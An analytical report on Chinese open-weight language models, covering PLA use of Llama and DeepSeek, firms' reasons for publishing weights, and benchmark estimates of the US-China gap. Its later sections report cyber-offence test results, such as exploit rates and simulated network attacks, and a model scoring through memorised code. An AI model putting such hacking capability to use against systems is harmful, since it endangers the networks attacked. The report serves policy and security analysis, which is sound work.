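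McFaul and Bresnick, who study Chinese military AI at Georgetown University, describe some of these requests in more detail in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. One unit wanted a DeepSeek system to translate documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. Others asked for DeepSeek models to help control groups of unmanned vehicles, support "psychological attack" and propaganda, and work with a training ground for cyber operations that could carry out "intelligent penetration". McFaul and Bresnick caution that public documents don't support comprehensive claims about what the PLA has adopted.

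NORINCO's record suggests a shift from foreign to Chinese models. Its researchers wrote about Llama 2 in August 2024, another of its institutes applied to patent an intelligence model based on ChatGLM in October, and in February 2025 the company unveiled a military vehicle that it said ran on DeepSeek. But these were different teams with different purposes. The wider evidence is also hard to compare, because it comes mostly from papers and patents for Llama and mostly from tenders for DeepSeek. Nobody has published a count of tenders that asked for Llama before 2025, so it is hard to tell how many buyers switched and how many were buying their first language model.

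Chinese forces have political reasons to prefer a domestic model. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* reports that DeepSeek's success is seen in China as an achievement in "algorithmic sovereignty", or independence from foreign technology. The simpler explanation for preferring DeepSeek is that its models were far better than the Llama versions in the earlier papers.

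A model with a Chinese name could still be built on Llama. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which the United States bans from sale to China, for research with "DeepSeek-70B" and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The only 70-billion-parameter model DeepSeek had published was the version of R1 that it had distilled into Llama, so the laboratory was probably planning to use Meta's weights.

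### What the researchers could have used instead

These cases show that people in the PLA and the Chinese defence industry worked with Llama. Whether it gave them an advantage depends partly on which other models were available to them, and a rough comparison is possible for ChatBIT. The table gives scores that Bai and colleagues collected in 2023. Random guessing would score about 25 on either test.

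| Model | Developer | Parameters | MMLU (English) | C-Eval (Chinese) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B | Meta | 13 billion | 47.7 | 31.8 |
| ChatGLM2-6B | Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI | 6 billion | 47.9 | 51.7 |
| Qwen-14B | Alibaba | 14 billion | 66.3 | 72.1 |

ChatGLM2 came out in June 2023, a year before the ChatBIT paper. It matched the first Llama in English at half the size and was far better in Chinese, which ChatBIT's users would mostly use. The team may have started before such models were available, or chosen Llama because Vicuna had already shown how to turn it into a chatbot. If Meta had never released Llama, the researchers could have had a free substitute within about four months of Llama's actual release date.

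That estimate could be too short, since some of the substitutes drew on Llama. Alibaba used Llama's design for Qwen, and without it might have taken longer or produced a weaker model. This concern applies less to ChatGLM2, because Tsinghua and Zhipu had published a language model of their own in 2022, before Llama existed.

A good substitute makes it less likely that Llama gave the PLA a lasting advantage, but direct evidence would have to come from the PLA's operations. None of the papers, patents or tenders compares a unit's performance before and after it began to use Llama. AVIC's improvement was in a simulation, and Haver warns that suppliers have reasons to exaggerate. Haver also thinks language models could make Chinese military intelligence worse if officers trust invented facts or models that follow the Communist Party's ideology too closely.

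Public documents could also understate the use of Llama. The PLA does not have to publish its most sensitive work, and a unit that downloaded the weights would not have needed to issue a tender for them. Outsiders also cannot compare ChatBIT's weights with Meta's, because ChatBIT's developers have not released theirs.

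## Why Chinese firms release open weights, and where they have stopped

By December 2025, more than a dozen Chinese organisations were publishing the weights of strong language models, according to Stanford HAI. They had much less to spend than their American competitors. USCC cites an estimate that Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta invested at least $350 billion in AI infrastructure in 2025, while China's main cloud companies invested less than $40 billion, though another estimate for China was $98 billion. Five of the best-known Chinese developers have found different ways to earn money while publishing their weights, even though companies short of money would seem to have the most reason to charge for their models. In spring 2026, two of the five kept some new models closed.

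### How the five firms earn money

Alibaba is China's leading cloud provider, so it can sell the computing that its free models need. In April 2025 it published Qwen3 in eight sizes, from 0.6 billion to 235 billion parameters. The Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use, change and resell the models. Some versions of Qwen2.5, released the year before, had tighter limits. A customer can try a small model for free and later pay Alibaba to run a large one. Alibaba also adapts Qwen for large companies and names HP and AstraZeneca as clients, though this doesn't show whether a free model attracted them. Singapore's national AI programme chose Qwen3 as the base for its main language model, and Stanford HAI thinks this may bring Alibaba's cloud more business from Southeast Asia.

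DeepSeek has no cloud business. It grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer, which paid for its research, so it could afford to earn little. It published R1 under the MIT licence, which imposes almost no conditions, although it had restricted large-scale commercial use of V3 only a month earlier. It sells access to its models at very low prices and has reportedly installed them on the servers of Chinese public bodies. At least 72 local government agencies were using versions of its models by March 2025, according to a report that Stanford HAI cites. In October 2026, DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion with backing from Tencent, according to Peng (2026), in *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split*. Outside investors on that scale will probably expect it to earn more.

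Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, began at Tsinghua University, and its investors include Alibaba, Tencent and state bodies. It released GLM-4.5 under the MIT licence in July 2025. Like DeepSeek, it depends on other companies' data centres. It also sells access to its models directly. According to AI Proem's *Inside China's AI Monetization Engine*, it charges about 70% less for text generated by GLM-5.1 than Anthropic does for text generated by Claude Sonnet 4.6. Digital Today reported that Z.ai's chief executive, Zhang Peng, told investors in 2026 that customers who had planned to run its open models on their own servers were gradually changing their plans. For these customers, the free download served as a trial of a paid service.

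Former engineers from the surveillance company SenseTime founded MiniMax in 2021. It publishes language models and makes video generators. In January 2026 it raised $619 million by listing in Hong Kong, and its share price doubled on the first day. USCC takes this as a sign that investors see commercial potential in open models, but the investors were buying the whole company, including its video business. MiniMax published its video model H3 in August 2026. Sixteen chip makers and developer communities, including Huawei's chip business, AMD and Intel, announced support for it the same day, according to Global Times' *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models*. Most of them would have had no model files to work with if H3 had been closed.

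Moonshot AI kept its first Kimi model closed and attracted few users, so it published the weights of later ones, according to the technology blog Interconnected. Its annual recurring revenue (current income projected over a year) passed $100 million in early March 2026, a month after it released Kimi K2.5, according to Chinese media reports relayed in CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026). Investors valued Moonshot at about $4 billion in late 2025. In May 2026 it raised $2 billion at a valuation above $20 billion, and its financial adviser put recurring revenue above $200 million, according to Fortune (2026). By October its valuation was about $50 billion and it was aiming for a Hong Kong listing in early 2027, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in The Geek's *Moonshot представила Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026).

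In May, investors valued Moonshot at roughly 100 times its yearly revenue and invested about ten times that revenue in a single round. If open releases made Moonshot famous, as Interconnected argues, they may have brought in more money from investors than from customers.

### Kimi K3, from hosted service to download

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 through its own apps and API, and promised the weights by 27 July. For eleven days, nobody outside the company could inspect or modify the model, as Axios pointed out in *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Beijing's municipal government was already promoting K3 as open-source on 18 July, in *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026), although the weights weren't yet available to download. In the meantime, Moonshot worked with hosting companies and the maintainers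 of open-source tools so that K3 would run on common software from the day the weights came out.

Moonshot published K3's weights on time, but under a stricter licence than Kimi K2's, which had only required very large products to display the model's name (Willison, 2026). Under the K3 licence, a company that sells access to models must sign a separate agreement before using K3 commercially if it and its affiliates have more than $20 million in revenue over any 12 months. A bank can still run K3 for its own staff without paying, and most software makers can build it into their products. Interconnected calls the threshold "comically low", since nearly every cloud platform that resells models is above it.

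Moonshot asked Microsoft, Amazon and Google for as much as 30% of their revenue from hosting K3, according to a Reuters report cited in Channel Insider's *Moonshot AI Seeks 30% Kimi K3 Revenue Share From US Cloud Giants*. Those talks were at an early stage and had produced no agreement, but the Chinese company Chinasoft International said in July that it had signed a revenue-sharing deal. If a host charged Moonshot's own price of $15 per million tokens of output, a 30% share would give Moonshot $4.50 without using any of Moonshot's chips. Z.ai charged $4.40 for the same amount of output from GLM-5.2 and had to pay for the computing.

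K3's size also protects Moonshot's business. K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so most of its weights are divided into separate groups, called experts, and only a few are used for each token. K3 has 896 experts and uses 16 at a time, or about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters. This saves a lot of computation but not much memory, because the next token may use different experts. Moonshot stores most of the weights in about four bits each, which makes the download 1.56 terabytes instead of the 5.6 terabytes it would be at 16 bits each.

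Few organisations have a machine that can hold a file this large in fast memory. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) recommends 64 accelerators for serving the model efficiently, but K3 will run on fewer. It barely fits on one server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips and needs at least 16 of the older B200 chips, according to *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) from vLLM, a free program for running language models. The cloud company Hyperstack ran it on 32 H100 chips, which are older still, for $64 an hour at the rate for spare capacity.

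At that rate, a month of continuous use costs about $46,000. The $64 for an hour's rent would buy about 4.3 million tokens of output from Moonshot, so a customer renting the chips would have to generate nearly 1,200 tokens a second to match Moonshot's price. In vLLM's tests, K3 produced 118 tokens a second for a single user, on newer hardware. Including what Moonshot charges for reading a customer's text would make renting look somewhat better. Even so, running K3 privately saves money only for an organisation with many simultaneous users. Others would do it for privacy or control. Analysts cited by Outlook Business also expected few users to run K3 on their own hardware.

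A release like this therefore mainly helps states and large technology companies that already have the chips. Some of the beneficiaries are American. Fortune reported that Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5, an earlier model, to generate early training data for Inkling, and that the coding company Cursor used an earlier Kimi model to help build its Composer 2 agent. Chinese releases now help a rival country's firms, as American critics said Llama did.

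### What else the firms gain by publishing

Some foreign customers won't send confidential data to a Chinese company's servers, and Interconnected gives this as one reason an open release suits Moonshot. Several American companies use Chinese models, including DoorDash, which gives Kimi K2.6 some of its simpler work, and Airbnb, which uses Qwen for customer service. But they may have cared more about price than where their data went.

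USCC repeats a rough estimate by a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that 80% of American start-ups build on Chinese models. This seems to overstate what the partner said. According to Thorbecke's *Why China can't quit 'open' AI*, the estimate covers only companies that pitch to the firm and already use open models.

Scientific American describes open weights as a way to borrow other companies' computing power, which fits Moonshot well. After K2.5 came out, Moonshot had to tighten its limits on how much customers could use the model, and some business clients offered to commit tens of millions of dollars for priority. Moonshot promised K3's weights before it ran out of capacity in July, so that shortage didn't cause the decision, but the company had good reason to expect it would run short. Alibaba has its own data centres, so it has less need of other companies' computing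 power.

Open releases may also help with recruitment. Stanford HAI describes them as a way for Chinese researchers to gain credibility among their peers abroad, and Thorbecke cites a former GitHub employee who sees open collaboration as a source of China's AI talent. Good researchers plausibly prefer an employer that lets them show their work. Neither source measures whether the firms that published weights hired better people than those that didn't. Competition for attention is easier to observe. Baidu's chief executive had been one of China's best-known defenders of closed models, but the company published the weights of Ernie 4.5 in June 2025, after DeepSeek's success.

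Another possible aim is to undercut American companies. In January 2026, USCC found that Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens, averaged over input and output, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost $4.81 and had the same score on a combined benchmark. K3 had less of a price advantage, and Axios compared its price to that of Anthropic's mid-range models. Moonshot then priced K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, a third lower, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. The table gives list prices from 2026.

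| Model | Developer | Price per million tokens of output | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | $50 | Fortune |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | $15 | Moonshot AI |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | $10 | Metro Libre |
| Qwen3.8-Max (outside China) | Alibaba | $6 | Global Times |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | $4.40 | Fortune |
| DeepSeek V4 | DeepSeek | $0.87 | Fortune |

A company can charge low prices without releasing its weights, but releasing them adds pressure to cut prices because other hosts can then offer the same model for less. Moonshot has weakened that pressure by requiring large hosts to negotiate with it. Low prices also don't have to mean small profits. A coding agent rereads the same files many times, and Moonshot charges $0.30 per million tokens for text its servers have recently processed and $3.00 for new text. Moonshot says that more than 90% of the input in coding work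 is repeated. At exactly 90%, input would cost an average of $0.57 per million tokens. AI Proem argues that repeated text makes up most of what coding customers pay for, and that people who look only at list prices underestimate how much Chinese firms earn from each customer. These firms may simply have found a profitable price.

The role of the state is harder to determine. USCC links the growth in Chinese open models, from 32 in 2022 to 337 in 2025, to government funding and policy. But much of the support it lists would help closed models equally. For example, three provincial-level governments have offered to cut cloud companies' power bills by up to half, and Beijing subsidises customers who use models through paid interfaces. Local governments in Beijing, Guangdong and Hangzhou have invested millions in open-source AI specifically, but this is a small sum compared with the cost of training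 leading models. Stanford HAI finds that the state has mostly encouraged open releases without paying for them directly, and that DeepSeek seems to have succeeded with little or no state support. Premier Li Qiang invited DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, to a government symposium only after V3 had attracted attention.

Firms may still publish weights partly to stay in political favour at home. In November 2026, *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem*, published by the Communist Party newspaper's website, People's Daily Online, assured readers that openness and commercial returns are compatible. Open weights also win political support abroad. After K3's release, when Washington was considering restrictions, more than 270 companies and organisations, including Nvidia and Microsoft, signed a letter supporting open models. The Chinese blogger translated in ChinaTalk's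 *Open Models are the United Front of AI* argues that far fewer would have defended K3 if it had been closed.

### What comes back to the developer

The title of USCC's report refers to two loops through which China might benefit from releasing open weights. The first is the cycle of adoption and improvement, which includes Chinese laboratories building on one another's work. For example, ByteDance fine-tuned one of Alibaba's small models to describe videos, and the result was the most downloaded model on Hugging Face in late 2025. In the second loop, factories, robots and logistics networks use small models and produce data for making better ones. USCC considers this loop especially hard for the United States to counter, because a factory can run a small model without the advanced chips that export controls cover.

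K3 is a well-documented example of the first loop. Moonshot published code that speeds up one of the model's main calculations, and vLLM's developers adapted it to more kinds of chip. An independent programmer, Shikhar Mishra, then made it faster on the H100, and within a day vLLM's developers had tested his changes on newer chips and begun building them into their own version. The company Inferact also trained a small companion model that predicts several tokens ahead for K3 to check, which raised the speed for a single user from 118 to 370 tokens a second. As far as vLLM's account shows, Moonshot paid for none of this work. The work made K3 faster and cheaper to run but no more capable, and Moonshot's competitors can use it too.

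The second loop is weak because a company that runs a model privately can keep its data to itself. The display maker BOE built a model for its factories from Chinese open models and its own production data. That data can improve BOE's factories without reaching the laboratories that trained the open models. Tang Jie, a cofounder of Z.ai, complained in April 2025 that China's high-quality data was fragmented. DeepSeek's work for local governments may be an exception, since state media reported that results went back to its developers. In most other cases, the second loop seems more likely to strengthen Chinese industry and the country's adoption lead than to help its laboratories reach the frontier.

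### The closed models of spring 2026

Over three days around the start of April 2026, Alibaba released three models that customers could use only through its own services. *The open-source runway* (Jordamøn, 2026) lists them as an improved image generator, the multimodal Qwen3.5-Omni, and Qwen3.6-Plus, which is designed for agent tasks. Newer versions of Alibaba's image and video models had also appeared on a commercial platform but not on Hugging Face. Z.ai decided to keep GLM-5-Turbo closed at about the same time.

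ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* attributes the closed releases to the companies' need for money. The Japanese investor Masayoshi Son had put nearly $100 billion into OpenAI and nothing into Chinese laboratories. Gulf investors had put about $15 billion into OpenAI and Anthropic, but only about $100 million into MiniMax and Z.ai. The Chinese state was spending heavily on chips but very little on the laboratories. South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI giants pivot toward proprietary models to drive revenue, performance* (2026) also describes the closed releases as an attempt to keep all the income from the models' use.

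Chujie Zheng, a Qwen researcher, wrote that building a leading flagship model always came first and that releasing smaller, less competitive ones was not particularly important or urgent. Digital Today notes that Qwen had become popular with developers mainly because of its small models. Alibaba seems to have decided that this popularity was worth less than before or was already secure.

The retreat was only partial, as Alibaba went on publishing some models alongside the closed ones. Other large Chinese companies had never been consistently open. According to ChinaTalk, Tencent and Baidu kept their flagship language models closed, and ByteDance and Kuaishou did the same with their best video generators. Alibaba and Z.ai both closed models, though Alibaba has a large cloud business and Z.ai does not, so a shortage of computing power cannot explain which firms did so. Both had models that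 they thought customers would pay for.

### The return to open flagships

ChinaTalk expected the shift to last, and thought that even a spectacular open release from DeepSeek would not change the other labs' business position. But by July Z.ai had published the weights of GLM-5.2, a 744-billion-parameter model, and it published GLM-5.3 in August. Alibaba launched Qwen3.8-Max that month, called it the most powerful Qwen model so far, and said it would release the weights a week later. The model has 2.4 trillion parameters, about ten times as many as the largest Qwen3 model of April 2025.

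Alibaba said it wanted to reduce costs and remove barriers for developers. It also had a competitive reason, because Moonshot had just won worldwide attention with K3. Another likely reason is that releasing a 2.4-trillion-parameter model costs its maker less revenue than releasing a small one. Most customers can't run a model that large themselves, so they will still pay a host, and Alibaba is a large host. If this is right, open releases become less commercially risky as models grow, at least for a company that has a cloud business or can make other hosts share their income.

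In the new releases, the developer sells access first and publishes the weights soon afterwards. Moonshot did this again with K3.1 Pro, which it offered through its API on 23 October and as a download on 4 November, under the same licence conditions as K3. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed the release. A 12-day delay gives the developer a short monopoly when interest is highest, but hardly slows a rival country.

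Moonshot also removed cybersecurity data from K3.1 Pro's training to limit misuse. On one test of hacking skills, the published model solved 81% of the problems, compared with 90.5% for a version without the restrictions, according to Metro Libre. Moonshot chose not to publish the stronger version. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* predicts that China will keep mixing open and closed models, since both can serve the national interest.

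Meta similarly closed its newest model in spring 2026, then published a large one within months under a licence that also requires large cloud companies to negotiate. But the model Meta published was no longer its best, whereas Moonshot published its flagship within two weeks, with only the hacking skills reduced. Meta has advertising income and enough data centres to serve its own users. Moonshot needs other companies to run its models, and they are more likely to run its best one.

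## Benchmark measurements of the gap

In late November 2026, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 18 points on the Intelligence Index, which the firm Artificial Analysis compiles from several tests. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware. In August the gap had been three points. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 both scored 60 then, while Claude Opus 5 scored 63.

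Part of this change comes from the index itself, because Artificial Analysis altered its tests in the autumn. Chinese models did worse on some of the new tests, such as one that measures how often a model makes things up. K3.1 Pro scored 13 points lower than K3 had in August, but is unlikely to be that much worse than the model it replaced. American firms had also released stronger models. K3 fell from third in July to ninth by mid-September, behind new models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

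Index points don't show how long a country would need to catch up, so analysts also measure the gap in months. The newest such figure covers only cyber skills, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. It comes from *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Barry found that GLM-5.3, the best open model on this measure, was as good as the best closed models had been six to seven months earlier.

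The software non-profit Mozilla estimated a gap of 4.4 months in general ability from data up to 1 September, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The gap is probably wider now, because American firms have since gained more in the rankings than Chinese ones. In November, Tom's Hardware made its own projection that the gap could reach nine months if distilling American models became harder.

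### How to turn scores into months

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Kimi K2.6, an open model that Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. OpenAI's GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, scored 150.0. The simplest estimate of the lag is the time between the two releases, which is 256 days, or 8.4 months.

Epoch AI counts from a later date, 17 November, the last day on which the best closed models were no better than K2.6. After GPT-5 came out, the frontier hardly moved until Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5, on 18 November. By this count, K2.6 was 5.1 months behind.

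Epoch AI also allows for errors in the scores by repeatedly drawing random samples from its benchmark results and recalculating the index each time. If an open model scores higher than an older closed one in at least 5% of the recalculations, Epoch AI treats it as having caught up, even though the closed model may probably be better. The last row of the table assumes that K2.6 would pass this test against Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, which led until early February 2026.

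| How to count | Starting date | K2.6's lag at its release |
|---|---|---|
| From the release of the model it matched | 7 August 2025 | 8.4 months |
| From the last day the frontier was no better | 17 November 2025 | 5.1 months |
| The same, allowing for errors in the scores | 4 February 2026 | 2.5 months |

The lag also grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out. By the second method, K2.6 would have been 6.3 months behind on 28 May if nothing had replaced it. Epoch AI therefore averages the daily lag. From 1 January to 28 May 2026, open models were four months behind on average. When Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher score, the average rose to six months.

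The gap averaged 8 points over the same period, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

### Open against closed, and China against the United States

In October 2025, Epoch AI found that open models had been three months behind on average since January 2023, or about 7 points. It also compared models by country and found that Chinese models had been an average of seven months behind American ones since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Every model at the frontier in that time was American.

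The two averages differ mainly because the best open models in the early years were often not Chinese. In Epoch AI's 2025 data, for example, the largest Llama 3.1 model scored 128.1, compared with 128.4 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, released six weeks before Llama 3.1, scored 125.5. Llama 3.1 narrowed the gap between open and closed models, but not the gap between Chinese and American models, because it was American.

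The open–closed gap better reflects the models a rival country can use than those it can build, which the China–US gap comes closer to measuring. If Epoch AI computed both averages in the same way, a Chinese engineer could typically download a model three months behind the frontier when the best Chinese-built model was seven months behind. The four-month difference gives a rough idea of how much better the available foreign models were, though some of these were French rather than American. It doesn't show how much they helped Chinese developers build their own.

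By 2026 the gap between open and closed models was nearly the same as the gap between Chinese and US models, because the best open models were Chinese and closed Chinese models were no better. The closed Qwen3.6-Plus, for example, scored 149.1 on Epoch AI's index, below the open K2.6. The four-month lag of 2026 is not evidence that the gap had almost halved from the older seven-month average for China, because that average includes 2023 and early 2024, when Chinese developers had only just begun to release large language models.

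### CAISI's tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2

The US government tests foreign and domestic models at its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. CAISI (2026) reported in May that DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model released in April, was about eight months behind the frontier and performed about as well as GPT-5. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months old.

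CAISI's method comes from item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. Suppose one student gets 80% on an easy paper and another gets 60% on a hard one. If enough other students have sat both papers, an examiner can estimate how hard each question is and how able each student is, and so compare the two. CAISI treats models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. The probability that a model solves a task is

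1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

where θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. A computer finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results.

CAISI then converts ability to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5, the best model in the comparison, scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving, Opus 4.6 would have a 76% chance and GPT-5.5 a 93% chance.

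CAISI estimated the lag in months from 35 models and 16 benchmarks, drawing one trend line through the leading American models and another through the leading Chinese ones. The Chinese line runs about eight months behind. This method doesn't depend on one pair of models or need every model to have taken every test. But it gives each model a single ability score, so a model that is excellent at mathematics and poor at hacking looks the same as one that is average at both.

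CAISI put the gap at eight months and Epoch AI put it at four in the same spring, partly because they measure it differently. CAISI's trend lines use models' release dates, as does the first row of the table above. If V4 Pro matched GPT-5, it was eight and a half months behind by release dates, but only 5.2 months behind the last day on which GPT-5's level was still the frontier on Epoch AI's index. The remaining difference comes from Epoch AI's allowance for errors and from the choice of tests.

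CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model when it came out on 16 June 2026. Its overall ability was about the same as that of GPT-5.2, released on 11 December 2025, which puts the lag at six months. The research firm SemiAnalysis reached the same result with different tests. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, found that GLM-5.2 was the first open model to beat GPT-5.2, six months after GPT-5.2's release.

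Small details of how a test is set up can make an open model look weaker than it is. CAISI ran the mathematics tests with a prompt that Z.ai had recommended, and GLM-5.2's scores were 5–10% lower without it. CAISI also ran the Chinese models on servers it rented, and reproduced some of the developers' published scores to check that it had set the models up properly.

### Public and private tests

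When a benchmark's tasks are public, they can end up in a model's training data, and the developer can also train on similar tasks. Private tests make both harder. The table gives some of CAISI's results, in percent. ARC-AGI-2 is "semi-private" because the organisation that runs it may have exposed the tasks to a few outside companies.

| Test | Tasks public? | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
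|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Yes | 100 | 92 | 97 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | Yes | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | Yes | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | Yes | 71 | 46 | 32 |
| PortBench (translating programs) | No | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Semi-private | 79 | 63 | 46 |

V4 Pro was close to or ahead of Opus 4.6 on the first three tests and 14 to 17 points behind on the last three. GLM-5.2 shows a similar pattern. It scored 75 to Claude Opus 4.8's 87 on SWE-Bench Verified, and 42 to Opus 4.8's 61 on PortBench. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between those of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

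Secrecy can't be the whole explanation, since the hacking puzzles are public and V4 Pro did badly on them too. The last three tests are also harder. On the mathematics test, all three models score near the maximum, so differences between them hardly show. A developer that reports mostly easy tests will seem close to the frontier, even without cheating. CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, while DeepSeek could choose which results to publish.

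Moonshot's figures for Kimi K3 were also flattering. According to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that the company published, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. These results put K3 roughly level with GPT-5.6 Sol, but cyber tests by the British and American governments the same month did not show the two models to be level.

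Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* describes training models to do well on benchmarks as standard across the industry, not just among Chinese firms, with many companies buying training data that resembles the benchmarks on which they trail. Comparisons between laboratories would still be fair if they all did this equally. But Epoch AI thinks open developers plausibly do it more, because their models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, and warns that its four-month figure may therefore be too low.

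In *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, Pogorelec (2026) reports on a test of the model by the security firm Irregular. Code the model had memorised contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Memorised code might help someone attack a widely used program, but a score that relies on it is weak evidence of how the model would do on a program it had never seen.

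### Hacking skills

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in cyber skills, because the lag is roughly how long defenders have to prepare before capabilities now limited to closed models are available for anyone to download. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind. AISI had previously measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

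The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, such as breaking a cipher or working out what a compiled program does. The models had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and V4 Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older. CAISI also found GLM-5.2's cyber skills comparable to Opus 4.6's.

The higher figure comes from long simulated attacks. One, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also seven months older and was not the best model of its time at hacking.

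Long tasks magnify small differences in reliability. If a model had to get 32 steps in a row right, it would finish 52% of the time with a 98% chance of success at each step, and 19% of the time with a 95% chance. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked a particular hacking skill or was bad at following a long plan. AISI also has far fewer long simulations than short tasks, so it gives the seven-month figure less weight.

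AISI limited how much text each model could process but not the cost of an attempt. A full attempt at a long simulation cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. An attacker with $85 could run V4 Pro about 70 times. If the attacker needs only one attempt to succeed, comparing single attempts exaggerates the difference between a cheap model and an expensive one, although extra attempts don't help with a step that the model can never complete.

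On 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot published K3's weights, the government institutes UK AISI and CAISI released a joint test of the model. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 better than GLM-5.2 but well behind the best American models. The top row of the table comes from "The Last Ones", and the other comes from ExploitBench, a set of 41 flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. A full exploit in ExploitBench lets the attacker run any code on the target.

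| Test | Kimi K3 | Best American models |
|---|---|---|
| Average step reached, out of 32 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Full exploits, out of 41 | 0 | 20 |

GLM-5.2 had reached step 11 on average. K3 also completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. Only four publicly released closed models had completed it before, and the best of those succeeded in six or seven of ten attempts. K3 can therefore attack a small, badly defended network on its own, but not reliably. The simulation has no defenders and doesn't penalise a model for setting off alarms, so a real network would be harder to attack. The institutes ran only a few tests on K3 and called the results preliminary.

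Z.ai released GLM-5.3 the following month, and Anthropic's tests suggest that it closed much of this gap. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that GLM-5.3 produced full exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had limited Mythos Preview to selected users in April because of its hacking ability. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, conclude that models of similar strength are now available to attackers.

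Anthropic sells closed models and gains if governments worry about open ones, but CAISI had already ranked GLM-5.3 similarly, calling it the most cyber-capable open model. The size of the lag is less certain. A match with Mythos Preview implies about four months, while Barry's index, which isn't limited to one benchmark, gives six to seven. Anthropic's success rates are also much lower than those in the joint test, where the best models succeeded on about half the flaws, so the two sets of numbers can't be combined. GLM-5.3 completed only three of Irregular's 13 long scenarios, according to Pogorelec.

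### Models that few people can use

A lag measured in months depends on release dates, which companies choose. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. They estimate that Fable was released about 114 days after Anthropic finished training Mythos, assuming that training ended in mid-February 2026.

These delays matter a lot when the whole gap is only a few months. On the exploit test, GLM-5.3 in August was about six months behind the presumed end of Mythos's training, four months behind the limited release of Mythos Preview and two months behind the public release of Fable. The two-month figure is the most relevant to a company choosing a supplier, and the six-month figure is the most relevant to a government that wants to know how far ahead its own laboratories are.

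Epoch AI can only score models with enough public results, so it leaves out unreleased models. It expects this to understate the gap between open and closed models, because the leading closed laboratories don't always release their best work. The national gap is likely understated too, because Chinese firms also hold models back, but probably for less time. However, nobody outside those firms knows what they have in reserve.

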